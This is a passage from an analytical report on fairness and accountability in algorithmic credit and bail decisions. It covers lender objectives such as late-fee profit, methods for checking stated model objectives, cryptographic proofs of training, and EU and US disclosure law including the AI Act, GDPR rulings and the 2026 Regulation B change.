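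Liu and colleagues tested two fairness rules in a model of lending, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 with separate figures for white and Black borrowers. The first rule required equal approval rates for both groups. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, this rule made it lend to many Black applicants who were unlikely to repay, and the group's average score fell. When the loss was ten times the profit, the average didn't fall. The second rule required equal approval rates only among people who would repay, and it didn't lower the average in either case.

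These results depend on the assumed gains and losses of 75 and 150 points. The model also assumes that refusing a loan doesn't change the applicant's score, so it counts the opportunities a refused person misses only as a growing gap between groups. If a lender underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. A score is also a narrow measure of welfare. By this formula, B's score would rise by 30 points on average, even if B were the borrower who had misjudged the fees.

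Liu and colleagues also suggest putting the borrower's interest directly into the objective. The lender would choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score while keeping its profit within a set amount of the maximum. It would then approve some people a profit-seeking lender refuses, but not people a loan would probably hurt. This approach requires a reliable estimate of how loans change borrowers' scores, and someone would have to decide how much profit the lender should give up.

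Giving more weight to fairness might not hurt the lender in the long run. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, model borrowers who can return after their first loan has changed their prospects. A policy that gives fairness more weight looks costly to the lender at first, but it can later become better for both sides because some of the extra borrowers repay and come back as safer customers. When they used credit score data and counted only the costs of approved loans, some policies that gave fairness more weight did better for both sides than policies that gave it a small weight.

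They also identify a way for a lender's results to improve because its borrowers are doing worse. Suppose a lender judges itself by how often its decisions are correct. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time. If that person takes a loan, defaults and now has only a 10% chance of repaying the next one, the lender can refuse and be right nine times in ten. A lender's accuracy might therefore rise because its own loans have harmed borrowers, even though accuracy sounds like a neutral target.

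### The lenders' case

Lenders reply that risky borrowers pay more because lending to them costs more. B's chance of default costs the lender $120 on average. Since only four in five people like B repay, each one who does has to pay $150 for the lender to break even, compared with about $32 for people like A. Card issuers wrote off 30.8% of balances a year for customers with scores below 620. A high price by itself is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, but the other $150 of B's $300 needs another explanation.

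Accurate prediction can also widen access. If a lender couldn't tell A from B and had equal numbers of each, it would have to charge both about $86. Many people like A would find that too expensive and stay away, leaving the lender with riskier customers and forcing the price up again. Economists call this adverse selection, and Blattner and colleagues cite research in which default models reduce it. They also cite warnings in the research literature that the same models can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups. The most direct support for the lenders' claim is that an algorithmic lender approved more applicants at lower rates, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

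The lenders' third argument, that competition protects borrowers, has the weakest evidence. If B could see the full cost, a rival could offer the same loan for $160 and win B's business. But a borrower who expects never to pay late compares the rival's $160 with the first lender's $100 in interest and stays with the first lender. Rivals might compete by cutting interest and relying on late fees for their profit. Customers who always pay on time would then get cheap credit at the expense of those who don't.

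Agarwal and colleagues point out that in a perfectly competitive market, banks would have had to replace every dollar of lost fees. The law could lower the total cost of borrowing only if competition was imperfect and customers overlooked some of the fees. Their results suggest that both were true in 2010. In B's case, late fees could fall from $200 to $50 before the lender lost money, so a limit above $50 would not by itself make the lender refuse B. A limit below $50 would, and the borrower who needed her car would lose a loan that was worth taking.

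### Records that would settle the question

To learn whether a lender's objective works against its customers, a regulator would first need to know how much the lender expected each borrower to pay in interest and in late fees. The regulator could then ask borrowers, when they sign, what they expect to pay. If people like B expected $180 in late fees and paid $200, the lenders' account would look right. If they expected $10, the lender would be profiting from a mistake, and the regulator could use the records to measure its size.

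Borrowers' later finances matter as well. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method for training a model to avoid long-term harm to a group of borrowers, using records of what happened after an earlier model's decisions. Developers don't need to assume a formula such as the 75 and 150 points, but the lender needs to record much more than whether each loan was repaid, for example each person's savings rate or ratio of debt to income two years after the decision.

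The most informative group to study would be applicants whom a profit model approves and a default model refuses. A lender could identify them by running both models on the same files, approve a random half, and compare the two halves' savings and debts after two years. It would also have to follow the refused applicants, perhaps through credit bureau records, because some would borrow elsewhere on worse terms. A second trial could give everyone in the group a loan but cap late fees for half, to separate the effect of the credit from that of its price. Lenders already test offers on random groups of customers to see which offers earn more, but they have little reason to pay for trials that might show that loans leave their most profitable customers worse off. A regulator would probably have to require such trials.

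## Can a stated objective be checked?

A lender could declare that it ranks applicants by risk of default while its model ranks them by expected profit, and nobody could tell from the declaration alone. An inspector could check the records of how the model was built, and a researcher could infer from the lender's decisions which aims could explain them. The lender could also use cryptography to prove some facts about its model without revealing the model.

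### Reading the training records

A developer's files contain most of what a declaration should cover. The training code includes the loss function and any extra weight given to particular past cases. The data definitions specify which accounts count as bad, and the change records should show when each new threshold was set and who approved it.

Publishing the code alone would achieve little. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that with machine learning, the code reveals only the method of learning, not the rule that the method produced from the data. But an inspector who only wants to know the target can usually identify it from a few lines of code and a table of past outcomes.

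Counting bad loans can sometimes show that a lender's stated objective is false, even if the inspector doesn't understand the model. Suppose a lender declares that its model is built to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within 18 months. An inspector applies that definition to the payment histories of 10,000 past borrowers and counts 600 bad loans, but the lender labelled only 450 of them bad in the training file. The other 150 borrowers also fell 90 days behind, but they paid their late fees and caught up, and the lender labelled them good. The declaration is therefore false, and a model fitted to these labels will favour borrowers like those 150.

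The inspector should also look for weights like those in Tavory and colleagues' method, which change what a model pursues without changing its labels.

Inspectors can also refit the model, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, but the result will differ slightly if the training program makes random choices, such as which past borrowers to use for each tree. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all these choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the run exactly. They also warn that someone can rerun a randomised program until it produces the result they want. For example, a lender could fit 500 versions of a model that predict default almost equally well, then keep the one whose approved borrowers pay the most in late fees. That version's target and loss function would still match the declaration, so inspectors could discover the lender's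 aim only from records of how it chose among the 500.

Checking a stated objective requires inside access. An outsider can submit test applications and compare the results, but Kroll and colleagues consider this the least powerful way to examine software. If two similar applicants get different answers, the outsider can't tell from this alone whether the lender wrote a special rule for one of them, the applicants fell on either side of an ordinary cut-off, or the model is very sensitive to small differences. Cofone and Strandburg's plan for disclosure in stages would give regulators the access they need.

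Even an inspector on the premises depends on files the lender controls. A program logs only the events its programmers chose to log, and staff can rewrite a log like any other file unless the organisation sends it to a separate, restricted system. Kroll and colleagues note that Volkswagen designed engine software to defeat emissions tests, and an organisation could likewise make a model look better under inspection than in use.

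### Working back from decisions

Decisions can be evidence of an aim when the files are missing or suspect. Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $100 and a default costs it $400. The lender approves city applicants whose chance of repayment is at least 80%, but requires 90% from rural applicants. Let *p* be the chance of repayment at the cut-off, *G* the gain from a repaid loan, *L* the loss from a default, and *w* the weight that the lender gives to a dollar earned from that group. At the cut-off the weighted gain equals the loss, so

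$$w\,pG = (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad w = \frac{(1-p)L}{pG}$$

For city applicants, *w* is (0.2 × 400)/(0.8 × 100), or 1. For rural applicants, it is (0.1 × 400)/(0.9 × 100), or about 0.44. The lender acts as though a dollar earned from a rural borrower were worth about 44 cents.

The calculation assumes that gains, losses and the accuracy of the lender's predictions are the same for both groups. Without that assumption, several explanations fit the same approvals, so even if the lender had declared that it cared only about profit, the calculation would not prove that it lied.

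| Possible explanation | What would be true of rural applicants |
|---|---|
| The lender values their repayments less | It counts each dollar earned from them as 44 cents |
| They bring in less | A repaid loan earns $44, perhaps because they seldom pay late fees |
| Their defaults cost more | A default costs $900 |
| The lender misjudges them | It thinks that people with a 90% chance of repaying have an 80% chance |

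The lender's accounts would show what rural loans earn and lose. Comparing its predictions with later repayments would show whether it misjudges rural applicants. Approvals alone aren't enough to distinguish between the four possibilities.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a fuller version of this method for programmes that rank people for a benefit. They first estimate how much each household would gain, then look for the weights that best explain the ranking. In their model, the value of helping household *i* is

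$$w_i\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta_{ij} + a\Big)$$

Here *Δ<sub>ij</sub>* is the household's gain on outcome *j*, such as health, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the importance of that outcome. The value of helping anyone at all is *a*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on that kind of household. A programme that puts the poor first may give them more weight. But it may also weight rich and poor equally if the poor gain more from the benefit, or even weight the rich more if the poor gain much more.

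The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. The government started payments in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 in 2000, which let the researchers estimate the effects on spending, children's health and school attendance. Indigenous households ranked well above others of similar income, size, age and education, but they also gained more from the money. Once the researchers allowed for this, the ranking implied a weight on indigenous households 17.4% lower than on others, whereas the ranking alone suggests a higher weight.

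That result is fragile. When the researchers used only a list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking, the estimated weight on indigenous households was higher than on other households, but the difference was barely distinguishable from zero. This matters for credit because outsiders usually see only approvals and refusals.

The method also needs an assumption about what the policy did not value. The researchers assumed that the programme gave no weight in itself to details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, though these details affected how much the household gained. Comparing households that differ only in such details shows whether the policy favoured larger gains. Without such an assumption, weights that leave out gains altogether would fit the ranking just as well. Omitting a relevant fact can also mislead the analyst. If a policy favours one race and the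 analysis leaves out race, the policy may seem to favour a certain income level.

Private firms need a different calculation because they often choose people for what the firm will earn from them rather than how much they will benefit. Björkegren and colleagues suggest replacing each person's gain with the outcome expected if the firm chooses that person, such as a lender's profit on a loan. An outsider would need the lender's income records to estimate that profit, so the method still requires inside access.

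Inferring weights from a ranking may be more useful for noticing changes than for confirming a stated objective. When Mexico revised its ranking of households in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households rose above that on others, and the extra weight on poorer households shrank. These changes would have been grounds to question an official's claim that the revision was purely technical.

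### Mistakes and preferences

A judge who claims to have considered only the risk of a missed hearing may be lying, or may be bad at judging risk. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that we can't tell which from release decisions without further assumptions. Any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions and some set of preferences if every fact about a defendant might affect how much the judge wants to detain them, or if the jailed defendants might have behaved in any way had they been released.

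To make a test possible, Rambachan assumes that some facts, such as earlier missed hearings, matter to the judge only as signs of risk, while others, such as race, may also affect the judge's preferences. The test also needs a limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released, which researchers can calculate if similar defendants also go to more lenient judges.

For example, suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants of one race who have never missed a hearing. She releases 50, and five of them miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of a similar 100, and nine miss court. Even if the ten people the lenient judge jailed would all have missed court, no more than 19 of the 100 would have missed court in total. So at most 14 of the 50 people the strict judge jailed, or 28%, would have missed court. The strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have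 missed a hearing before, and 40% of them miss court again.

A judge who predicts risk accurately and jails everyone above some level of it can't produce these figures. The people she released would have an average risk at or below that level, and the people she jailed would have an average risk at or above it. But this judge released a group with a 40% rate and jailed a group with a rate of at most 28%. No choice of level, and nothing she learned in the courtroom, can explain that. Either she misjudges risk, or earlier missed hearings matter to her for some other reason.

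Rambachan ran this kind of test on New York City judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. Those judges reacted too little to the difference between defendants at very low and very high risk. According to Rambachan, the New York bail study's conclusions about judges' mistakes required assuming that all the judges had the same preferences and equally good private information.

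Finding a mistake doesn't settle what to do about it. Rambachan estimated that if an algorithm handled only the very low-risk and very high-risk defendants of judges who made mistakes, the results would be at least as good as the judges' own. If it handled all of those judges' defendants, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight a court gives to missed hearings and to detention.

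Tests for racial bias have a similar limit. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, explain that the standard tests, which compare outcomes after release, can detect bias. That bias may come from a preference or from an inaccurate stereotype. The tests do not detect when a judge uses race as an accurate sign of risk.

A statistical tool is easier to check than a judge because its predictions are recorded. An inspector can compare them with outcomes and read the decision threshold separately, instead of inferring both the predictions and the threshold from the same decisions. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' case for models over judges, provided that inspectors have access to the tool.

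### Committing to a rule in advance

An organisation can alter its files before an inspector arrives. Kroll and colleagues describe ways to record the evidence beforehand so that later changes can be detected. One is a cryptographic commitment, in which a program turns a file, such as a county's scoring rule, into a short string of characters and a separate key for later checking the file against the string. Anyone may keep a copy of the string, but nobody can work out the file from it, and the county can't later produce a different file that matches it.

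Suppose a county publishes a commitment on 1 March to a rule with a detention threshold of 50%. It lowers the threshold to 40% in May without telling anyone, and in June its tool recommends detention for a defendant with a 45% risk. If the defendant challenges this, a court can order the county to hand over the rule and its key. The 50% rule matches the commitment but would not have recommended detention, and the 40% rule doesn't match the commitment.

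The county might claim to have lost the key. A court could then assume that the missing file would have hurt the county's case, but Kroll and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lender would publish commitments to its rule, to an applicant's data and to the decision, then prove that the rule, applied to the data, gives that decision. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the formula or the applicant's finances. If the lender used the same commitment to its rule for every applicant, the proofs would also show that it had applied one rule to all of them.

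Such proofs turn a calculation into a large set of equations that hold only if every step is right. The lender commits to all the intermediate values, and the checker tests the equations at random points the lender couldn't choose. The equations are built so that a single wrong step makes almost every test fail.

A lender can also prove selected facts about its rule, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were changed. Gillis's work on age and marital status suggests that this particular proof might be of little use, because other facts on file can reveal a characteristic that the lender left out.

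These methods could also apply to courts' own secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* presents a system for surveillance orders, which judges keep secret so that suspects don't sabotage an investigation. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions, prove that those actions are consistent, and calculate totals together without revealing individual cases.

Kroll and colleagues state that a proof of this kind doesn't make the rule good policy. It also doesn't make the inputs true. If a clerk records a missed hearing against the wrong defendant, the county can still prove that it added the number of points the rule assigns for a missed hearing.

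### Proving how a model was trained

Newer proofs cover how a rule was trained as well as how it is used. *ZKBoost* (2026) deals with XGBoost, a program for fitting boosted decision trees, the type of model used in the New York bail study and in Blattner and colleagues' credit tests. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that running the training program on that dataset produces that model. The checker learns nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments.

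In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for large language models, the facts the developer must state publicly before the proof begins include the declared objective, the model's design, a set of test texts, a commitment to the numbers that make up the model, and a claimed result. The proof establishes that the committed model gets that result on those texts, as measured by the declared objective. A developer who had also pursued some other aim could still produce a valid proof.

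Proofs of training leave similar gaps in lending. The lender that labelled 150 late payers as good could prove that it had trained its model on its file. An inspector would still have to check the committed file against borrowers' real payment histories. The lender with 500 versions could supply a valid proof for whichever one it kept.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that optimising an unweighted average is already a statement about how value should be distributed. So even if a lender proved that it had minimised average error, questions about values would remain.

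The developer has to do most of the computation. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, methods that produce short, quickly checked proofs still require too much computation to be practical for a calculation as large as training. Another method requires much less computation from the developer, but the size of its proofs and the time needed to check them grow in proportion to the size of the calculation. The researchers combined the two approaches and compressed the training data, the largest part of what they had to prove.

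*zkDL* (2023), a method for neural networks, saves space by proving many training steps together. The size of its commitments grows with the square root of the data they cover, so a block of numbers 100 times as large needs a commitment about ten times as long. A lender can't tell from growth rates like this one how much time or money a proof would take. A credit model with a few hundred inputs should take far less of both to prove than a language model, but a regulator would want a trial on real lending data before demanding a proof for every refit.

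### Thresholds and later changes

A proof of training covers only the model, so the organisation needs to make a dated commitment to each version of the whole decision rule, including the threshold, the release grid and any prices. It also needs to log the version used, the score, the recommendation and the final decision for every case.

Someone has to check that the log is complete, because an organisation could leave out the cases that embarrass it. A court can compare the entries with its list of hearings. A lender can give each applicant a receipt, and a regulator can ask a sample of applicants for their receipts and check them against the log. The log will also show how often judges or loan officers departed from the recommendation, but not why.

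### What suits a county court and a large lender

The PSA's formula is public, so a county that uses it mostly needs inexpensive records: every past version of the release grid, with dates and names, and a log of scores, recommendations and judges' decisions. A weekly cryptographic commitment to the log would prevent anyone from changing it undetected. Inferring the objective from decisions is better suited to a state agency, because Rambachan's test needs many cases and judges who receive similar ones, and one county may have only a few judges. A county that buys a tool with a secret formula should require in the contract that an independent inspector be allowed to examine the tool.

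Checking a large lender's stated objective requires a regulator with the power to open its files, because outsiders can't see its labels, its weights, the late fees it expects or the versions it rejected. The regulator could require a commitment to each model, training file, seed and threshold on the day the lender starts using it, then inspect a sample without warning. It wouldn't need zero-knowledge proofs, since it could look at the files. The proofs would be more useful to people who can't, such as a refused applicant who wants to know whether the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

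A large lender also makes enough decisions for a regulator to calculate the weights they imply each year, using the lender's own figures for gains and losses. If a dollar from rural borrowers still seemed to count for 44 cents, the regulator could ask the lender to explain why.

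## What the law makes courts and lenders disclose

A regulator can question a lender's objective only if it has the power to see the lender's records, and a defendant or applicant can question one only if somebody has to tell them what it is. A European Union law requires developers to write down what certain systems optimise, but it doesn't yet apply to credit or court systems, and developers will give the statement to officials. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone, but they don't have to state their objective. In Idaho, anyone may inspect the records behind a bail tool, though nobody has to summarise what the tool optimises.

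### Europe's technical file

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its developer, which the Act calls the provider, must write a technical file and then keep it up to date. Under point 2(b) of the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the file's contents, the file must state "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the assumptions behind them.

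Other entries would help an inspector test that statement. The developer must explain how it obtained, selected and labelled the training data, how it measured accuracy, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. It must also include signed and dated test reports and describe relevant changes over the system's life. An inspector could check whether the declared target matches the labelling procedure.

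The duty is limited because the word "designed" seems to refer to the stated objective, and a fitted model can favour something its designers never intended. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV*, covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", so the legislators knew that an objective can go unstated. But point 2(b) doesn't clearly require a developer to look for implicit objectives.

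The file may also leave out the decision rule. A firm that sells a credit score writes the file, while the bank that buys the score chooses the cut-off and the interest rates. Annex IV doesn't require the bank to add these. If the bank builds its own model, it has to write the file itself, but it could argue that a cut-off chosen by its credit committee is not part of the system. The only trade-offs the file must explain are those the developer made to meet the Act's technical requirements. A developer that gave late fees extra weight during training could call this a commercial choice and leave it out of the entry on trade-offs.

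Annex IV also does not specify how precisely a lender must describe what its model is built to optimise. A lender could write "accurate assessment of creditworthiness" whether the model predicts default or profit, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from the phrase. The requirement's effect will depend largely on whether the authorities accept such answers.

### Which credit and court systems the Act covers

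Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes any AI system intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. It doesn't include systems that assess companies' credit. Developers of some other listed systems can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that their system does only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

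The law is less clear on bail because Annex III doesn't mention it. The annex does list systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A score that a judge consults before deciding on detention probably falls into this category. A separate entry covers tools that police, prosecutors and other law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend, as long as the assessment isn't based solely on profiling.

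If the tool does rest solely on profiling or on personality traits, the Act has banned it since February 2025. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. This exception fits bail awkwardly because, even if there is solid evidence that a defendant committed the offence charged, a pretrial score predicts a different offence that hasn't happened. A court would also have to decide whether a score based on age, criminal record and the current charge rests solely on profiling.

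The Act may also not cover a simple points system, because it defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to produce an output. The PSA's developers used data to work out how many points each factor deserved, but a clerk who adds up the points isn't inferring anything. If a European court bought a similar score, its vendor might argue that the Act doesn't apply. American courts and lenders have to follow the Act only if they operate in Europe or send their systems' output there.

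### Who will see the answer

The Act gives each audience a different amount of information, and only public authorities are entitled to the statement of what the system optimises.

| Audience | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| National authorities | The whole technical file on request, for ten years after the system goes on the market; in some cases the training data and source code |
| The bank or court using the system | Instructions for use, which cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, suitable input data and how to interpret the output |
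| The person affected | Notice that a high-risk system was involved; on request, an explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision |
| The public | A database entry with the intended purpose, a brief account of the data and operating logic, and usually the instructions for use |

Banks and the public will see the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the developer has in mind, such as helping lenders decide on personal loans. In the earlier example, the wording could be the same whether the model ranked A, the safer borrower, above B, who pays more in late fees, or B above A. The database entry will also describe the operating logic, but only briefly, and entries for law enforcement tools go into a part the public can't open.

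Banks that use credit scores, and public bodies that use most other high-risk systems, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using them. A bank's assessment describes how it will use the score, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed and how the bank will respond if they are. This covers some of the aims a developer leaves out, such as limiting hardship among refused applicants. The bank sends the results to the authority that supervises the market but doesn't have to give them to applicants.

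These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved the date for credit, court and law enforcement systems to 2 December 2027. Even then, the rules will generally not cover a system already on the market until its developer significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore keep using an old scorecard for years without anyone writing the required file. The Act sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities.

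### What a European borrower can already ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given European borrowers some rights since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have settled much of what these rules mean for credit scores.

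The first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a borrower could have been unable to get an explanation from either firm, because the agency would have had no duty to give one and the lender wouldn't have known how the score worked.

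The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), arose when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The firm could not meet this duty by giving her a complicated formula, because she would not have understood it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

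An explanation of that kind could reveal a model's objective by accident. Suppose a lender refuses A a loan because its model predicts profit and she never pays late. If the lender honestly explains how different data would have changed the result, it has to tell her that she would have got the loan if she had missed a few due dates. That would hardly ever be true of a model that predicts default. But the Court didn't require firms to give this kind of explanation, and a lender that wanted to hide its objective could describe its procedure in other terms. Neither judgment stated that "the logic involved" includes the target variable or the weight the lender gives each kind of mistake.

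*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also weakened the trade secrecy defence. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. A country can't pass a law that always favours secrecy. This procedure resembles the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg propose, except that one customer starts the process and usually only that customer learns the result.

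A revised EU directive on consumer credit, which countries must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a similar right directly against the lender. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks involved, and for a person to review the decision. When criminal courts decide on detention before trial, a separate directive on data in criminal cases applies instead of the GDPR, so defendants can't rely on the two judgments in the same way.

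### American notices explain refusals

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice, which either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them.

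The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to be the real ones. A lender that uses a scoring system must choose them from the factors the system actually scored. It can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repayment. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must disclose the bankruptcy, so the applicant learns part of the decision rule. But the lender doesn't have to disclose an ordinary cut-off, and the CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

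Lenders also have some choice about which reasons to give. The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose them. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for people who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. The figures here are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
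|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 38 | 32 |

If the lender gives two reasons, under the first method they are the age of the oldest account (15 points short) and recent applications (13 points short). Under the second, they are the payment record (25 points short) and the age of the oldest account (18 points short). Either notice shows where the applicant lost points, but not what the lender was trying to predict when it decided how many points to give.

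Even an accurate notice can mislead an applicant about the objective. According to the CFPB, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If a lender used a profit model and refused A because she paid too punctually, it could apparently write "payment history". A would naturally assume her record was bad and might try to improve it, which would make her even less attractive to that lender.

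B, whose application succeeds, learns even less. A lender must give reasons only when it refuses an application or makes another unfavourable decision, and it can notify a successful applicant by handing over the card or the money. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can require a lender to tell borrowers that their credit reports led to worse terms, but not that it expects them to pay late. An exploitative objective mostly harms people who get the loan, so notices to refused applicants are a poor way to detect it.

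On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars about lenders' use of algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, the CFPB (2022) told lenders that they must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms, and warned that methods of explaining a model after the fact only approximate it. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), added that a lender can't tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe why it refused the applicant.

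The withdrawn circulars were policy statements about how to read the existing rules, which still require every lender to give specific and accurate reasons, whatever kind of model it uses. The withdrawal removed some useful detail about how lenders can comply, along with a clear statement for applicants that complexity is no excuse. Neither circular required a lender to disclose its objective.

### The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B

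Until 2026, Regulation B let applicants challenge a lender's policy because of its effects, without proving the lender's intent. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in effect from 21 July, ended this. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not allow claims based on disparate impact.

The bureau argued that ECOA's wording, unlike that of some other discrimination laws, doesn't refer to effects. It acknowledged that committee reports in both houses of Congress in the 1970s supported claims based on effects, and that the Federal Reserve had relied on those reports when it wrote the old rule. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. It says the Supreme Court treated those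 words favourably when it accepted claims based on effects in employment law. It adds that Congress amended the Act several times over 50 years without objecting to the old rule. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA, and both readings are arguable.

Lenders can still break the new rule by using a neutral factor as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, if they designed or applied it intending to help or harm a group. This covers masking, as when a lender defines a bad loan as one paid 30 days late because it wants fewer customers from a certain neighbourhood. If most people there are black, an applicant could previously have begun a case by showing that the definition led to many more refusals of black applicants. Under Regulation B, the applicant must now show that the lender chose the definition to produce that result.

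The change therefore makes records of the objective more valuable as evidence, but it doesn't require lenders to create them. NCLC notes that the record-keeping rules haven't changed. Those rules cover applications and the information lenders use to evaluate them, but don't clearly cover the targets and weights that a developer tried and rejected. An applicant will rarely have other proof of why a lender chose its target.

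Other laws still allow claims based on effects. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so borrowers can bring them over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on these claims, but it can't overturn the Court's decision. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans depend on state law. NCLC finds laws against credit discrimination in every state except Mississippi, and lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones. Not all of these laws cover unintended effects.

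The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact. The association claims that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The complaint has some merit, but looking at race while testing several neutral models is different from scoring applicants by race, and a court could allow the first and forbid the second.

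Opponents of the federal change have brought two cases:

- **Washington, D.C.** The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has three other plaintiffs, including BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test their models for discrimination. They filed it on 27 May. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.
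- **Massachusetts.** The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Consumer Law Center is one of the organisations representing them, so its account of the rule is also an advocate's.

The new rule remains in force while the cases continue. Mondaq expects whichever side loses in Washington to appeal, and thinks the Supreme Court may eventually rule that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. If it did, a later head of the CFPB couldn't restore the old rule unless Congress passed a new law.

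Outsiders will also have less data for testing what lenders do. A second CFPB rule, of 1 May 2026, recorded in *12 CFR Part 1002*, reduced what lenders must report on loans to small businesses, so they no longer have to report prices or reasons for refusal. Researchers could have used that data to look for signs of a lender's objective, as Ru and Schoar did with card offers, although the data wouldn't have included the objective itself.

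### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors come closer than the CFPB to asking what a model is for. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal regulators on 17 April, advises that good model development generally starts with "a clear statement of purpose". It also recommends that banks document their main modelling choices, have independent experts challenge them, and compare a model's predictions with what happened. It says a bank that buys a model should try to understand its design and the data behind it, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

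The guidance contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and many online lenders aren't banks.

The guidance also aims to limit model risk rather than to require disclosure. It defines model risk as the danger of adverse financial consequences, and its examples are a bank's own losses, mistaken accounts and bad decisions. A model that reliably found borrowers like B would present little risk in this sense, because it would do what the bank intended and make money. The statement of purpose would stay in the bank's files, available to supervisors but not to customers.

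The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists the documents that regulators cancelled when they issued the new guidance, including the 2011 general guidance on models and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance covers credit scores only as one of many kinds of model.

### Colorado and New York

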